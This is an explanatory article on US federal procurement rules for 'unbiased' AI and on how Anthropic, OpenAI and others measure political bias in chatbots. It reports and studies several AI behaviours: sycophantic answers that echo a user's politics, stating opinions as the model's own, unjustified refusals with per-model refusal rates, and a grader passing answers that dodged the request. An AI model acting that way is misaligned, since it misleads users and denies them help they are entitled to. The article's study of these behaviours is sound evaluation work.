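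The Office of Management and Budget, which issues spending and procurement rules for the White House, finished the guidance three weeks after its 120-day deadline. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to request four things from every vendor: a policy on acceptable use, a technical description of the model or its data, material to help users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about training, system prompts, content filters and changes made to satisfy foreign governments. Vought mentions the results of political bias tests only among these optional requests, so an agency can buy a chatbot without asking for any.

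The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. Agencies don't have to apply it to models they get under a free open-source licence, but they should still check these models. Writing in the online magazine Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Where practicable, agencies have to amend those contracts before they use an option to extend them.

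New solicitations had to include the terms from 11 December 2025, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists the guidance as in force since 11 March 2026 and due to lapse on 11 December 2027. The guidance sets no pass mark and doesn't require agencies to publish what vendors submit or which models they reject, so outsiders can't easily tell how strictly agencies apply it. The order also creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a company would need another legal basis to challenge an agency's decision.

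### Whose neutrality

Critics object that a government's definition of neutrality is itself political, and the text of the order offers good support for this objection. The only dogma it names is DEI, under which it lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Its three examples of biased AI are all the kind conservatives complain about, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The American Bazaar quoted a critic who complained that the leading labs were "just changing their speech to meet the political requirements of the moment".

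The two principles can also conflict. Psychologists have studied unconscious bias for decades and still argue about how well they can measure it. A truth-seeking model should describe that research, including its weaknesses, but an official could read that answer as promoting a dogma the order opposes. Vought softened this conflict a little by restating the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", so that his version, read on its own, applies equally to conservative dogmas.

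Supporters can reply that a government may choose what it buys. The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This is reasonable for, say, a tax office that wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions, and people don't have to use the government's version at home.

But the reply works only if developers keep the government's version separate from the one other customers use. They could do this with little effort through a system prompt, and the guidance lists customisable instructions among the controls agencies can ask about. If a developer instead retrains its main model to win federal contracts, the change affects every customer. Because one buyer sets the terms for all vendors, a later administration with a different idea of neutrality could then change many models at once.

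It is hard to say how much the order has influenced developers. OpenAI published its bias evaluation less than three months after the signing, when it was still unclear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). Anthropic followed in November, as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). However, Anthropic had trained its models on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024 and had reported political bias tests since February 2025, both before the order. Developers may also have influenced the government. The guidance gives "testing prompt pairs" as its example of a bias evaluation, and four weeks earlier Anthropic had released an automated test that uses such pairs.

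### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The test works in three steps. First, the model gets two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, for example to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and for the Republicans'. Next, it answers each one. Finally, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers on three measures:

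- Even-handedness: whether both requests got equally helpful answers. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example with a caveat or a counterargument.
- Refusals: whether the model declined to help.

The test has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes and questions about the model's opinion.

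| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic tested its own models with its website's system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. This probably helped Claude. Still, two rivals scored slightly higher than either Claude model, so the test doesn't look rigged in Anthropic's favour.

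Using a Claude model as the grader raises a similar concern. Anthropic checked this by having GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because the six models score about 90% on average, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree about 82% of the time. Both graders also come from developers whose models share a political lean, so they could overlook the same slant.

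The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on which model grades it.

The test has other limits, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. It mostly covers American politics, gives every topic equal weight and looks at a single reply to a short prompt. The percentage also doesn't show which side got the better answers. A model that scores 66% could favour the left in every failed pair, or favour each side in half of them.

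Sycophancy could even raise the score. A model that argues enthusiastically for whatever the user seems to believe will write equally good answers for a progressive and a conservative, and will pass. Such a model would rarely mention the other side, so the measure of opposing perspectives should detect it. None of the six models did well on that measure, and even Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in fewer than half of its answers.

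### Scores near the ceiling

Anthropic's even-handedness scores rose further in 2026. In April, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and Opus 4.7 scored 95%, according to *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement came on requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

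Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8 was much more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives, and that Sonnet 5 did so nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6, although their even-handedness scores were about the same. The increase in acknowledgment is probably the more meaningful change, because there was much more room for improvement.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced an even-handedness score of 99% for its Claude 5.5 models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a news site run by AI, describes a small outside check. A judge model from another developer rated Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs of mirrored prompts. When the site repeated some of the prompts, it found stronger evidence of uneven answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from Claude, for which it retested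 one pair.

The check is consistent with Anthropic's figure but can't confirm it, because a model with a true rate of 92% would still pass all 36 pairs about one time in twenty. Anthropic's own test can hardly measure further progress either, since the score is already 99%. Opus 4.8 scored within about a point of Sonnet 4.6 on that test, yet 43% of its answers in the Washington Post's test gave only left-leaning arguments.

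### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI based its October 2025 evaluation on how people use ChatGPT, and criticised tests like the Political Compass for covering only a small part of that use. Its researchers chose 100 topics from party platforms and cultural debates and wrote five questions on each. One question is neutral, two are mildly slanted (one liberal, one conservative), and two are emotionally charged (again, one of each). On immigration, for example, the neutral question asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't stopping it.

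ChatGPT answers each question, and GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it replies, looks for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- declining to answer without a good reason

It then gives the answer an overall score from 0 (no bias) to 1. The standard is strict enough that even the reference answers OpenAI wrote don't score zero.

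The worst bias scores for the older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o). OpenAI reports that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias, which would put its score between roughly 0.07 and 0.10, depending on which older model is the baseline. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Their most common faults were stating opinions as their own, covering only one side and amplifying the user's language.

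OpenAI found that charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models moved much further for a conservative user than for a progressive one. These results seem to conflict, but both make sense if a model starts left of centre and adapts to the user. Suppose its default is −2, where 0 is neutral, and it moves three points toward whoever is asking. It then answers a liberal at −5 and a conservative at +1, so its answer to the liberal is further from neutral. This explanation is untested because OpenAI didn't report the direction of the biased answers.

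Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objected that OpenAI never defines bias and instead measures behaviours it wants to stop. This is largely right, because a model could state no opinions, stay calm and still choose facts that favour one side, and OpenAI's evaluation would catch this only if the grader noticed. The evaluation also excludes web search and focuses on American English, though OpenAI says early results suggest the same kinds of bias appear in other regions.

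OpenAI's test penalises a model for amplifying the user's politics, which Anthropic's main score can reward. Using both would be more informative than using either one. Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes Andrew Hall, who ran the study of perceived slant, as saying that companies could also measure users' perceptions and adjust their models accordingly. Users, rather than the developers' own models, would then judge neutrality, but this would also reward answers that merely sound neutral.

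### Even-handed and still on the libertarian left

The even-handedness test and Sakhawat and colleagues' audit evidently measure different things. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest even-handedness score of the six models, but it was also the furthest into the libertarian-left quadrant in the audit. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest even-handedness score but was close to the middle of the cluster. Grok 4 was within a point of Gemini on even-handedness but about six points to its right on the economic axis.

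Anthropic's test mostly assigns the model a side to argue and compares the responses, whereas the Political Compass requires the model to choose a side. A model could therefore argue both sides equally well and still score as left-leaning on the Compass, just as a speechwriter could write equally strong speeches for and against a wealth tax and then vote for the tax.

The Political Compass can also turn a slight preference into a large score, just as a model with a slight preference for one party can pick that party's candidate in every race. That preference may barely show when a user asks for both sides of an issue.

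Some of Anthropic's pairs ask for the model's opinion, but they have little influence on the total score. If opinion questions are one of nine task types of equal size, a model could fail all of them, pass everything else and still score 89%.

A high even-handedness score is therefore no evidence that a developer has removed the lean, and a libertarian-left position on the compass is no evidence that a chatbot will write worse essays for conservatives. Even-handedness matters more to somebody who wants help drafting a speech, while the lean matters more to somebody who asks what to think about rent control.

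### Three aims for political answers

Developers can aim for a chatbot that refuses to take positions, presents both sides, or lets users choose a viewpoint, and in practice they combine these aims. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited opinions, to present several perspectives where there is no consensus, and to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. It has also trained Claude to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Companies that build products on Claude can give it a different perspective. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, "with the user in control".

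If a model refuses to take positions, its score on the Political Compass depends on how the researcher handles the refusals. Replacing them with random answers pulls the score toward the centre, while insisting on an answer can restore the full lean. Gemini, for example, refused every time in the Brookings study but scored far to the left in Sakhawat and colleagues' audit. If every developer chose refusal, the models would be extremely similar, but they would pass on no shared lean as long as they refused both sides equally. They would also be much less useful, which is why both companies count unjustified refusals as a fault.

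Presenting both sides of an issue doesn't necessarily change a model's score, because the test doesn't offer "there are good arguments on both sides" as an answer. It might change the score indirectly, since training GPT-4.1 on balanced answers about economics moved it almost five points to the right. This aim has the clearest benefit for users, because each answer gives them more than one view.

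Aiming for neutrality could still make developers' models more alike. OpenAI and Anthropic both have to decide where a balanced answer is appropriate. OpenAI's criterion is that "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic's is that empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Anthropic has also publicly released its test and hopes for a shared industry standard, which would make comparisons between companies much easier. Federal agencies that ask vendors for results from prompt pairs give developers another reason to adopt the test. But if every developer trained its models to pass it, they would all share the test's limitations, such as its focus on American politics.

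If users could choose a viewpoint, a model would have a different position on the compass for each setting. The order permits this, because it allows partisan judgements that a user asks for. People using the same chatbot would get more varied answers, but different companies' conservative settings might still give similar answers to one another.

Most people would probably never change the setting. Suppose the default is −4 on the economic axis, 80% of users keep it, 10% choose a conservative version at +4, and 10% choose a progressive version also at −4. The average across users is then −3.2, so the developers' choice of default would still determine most of the average lean.
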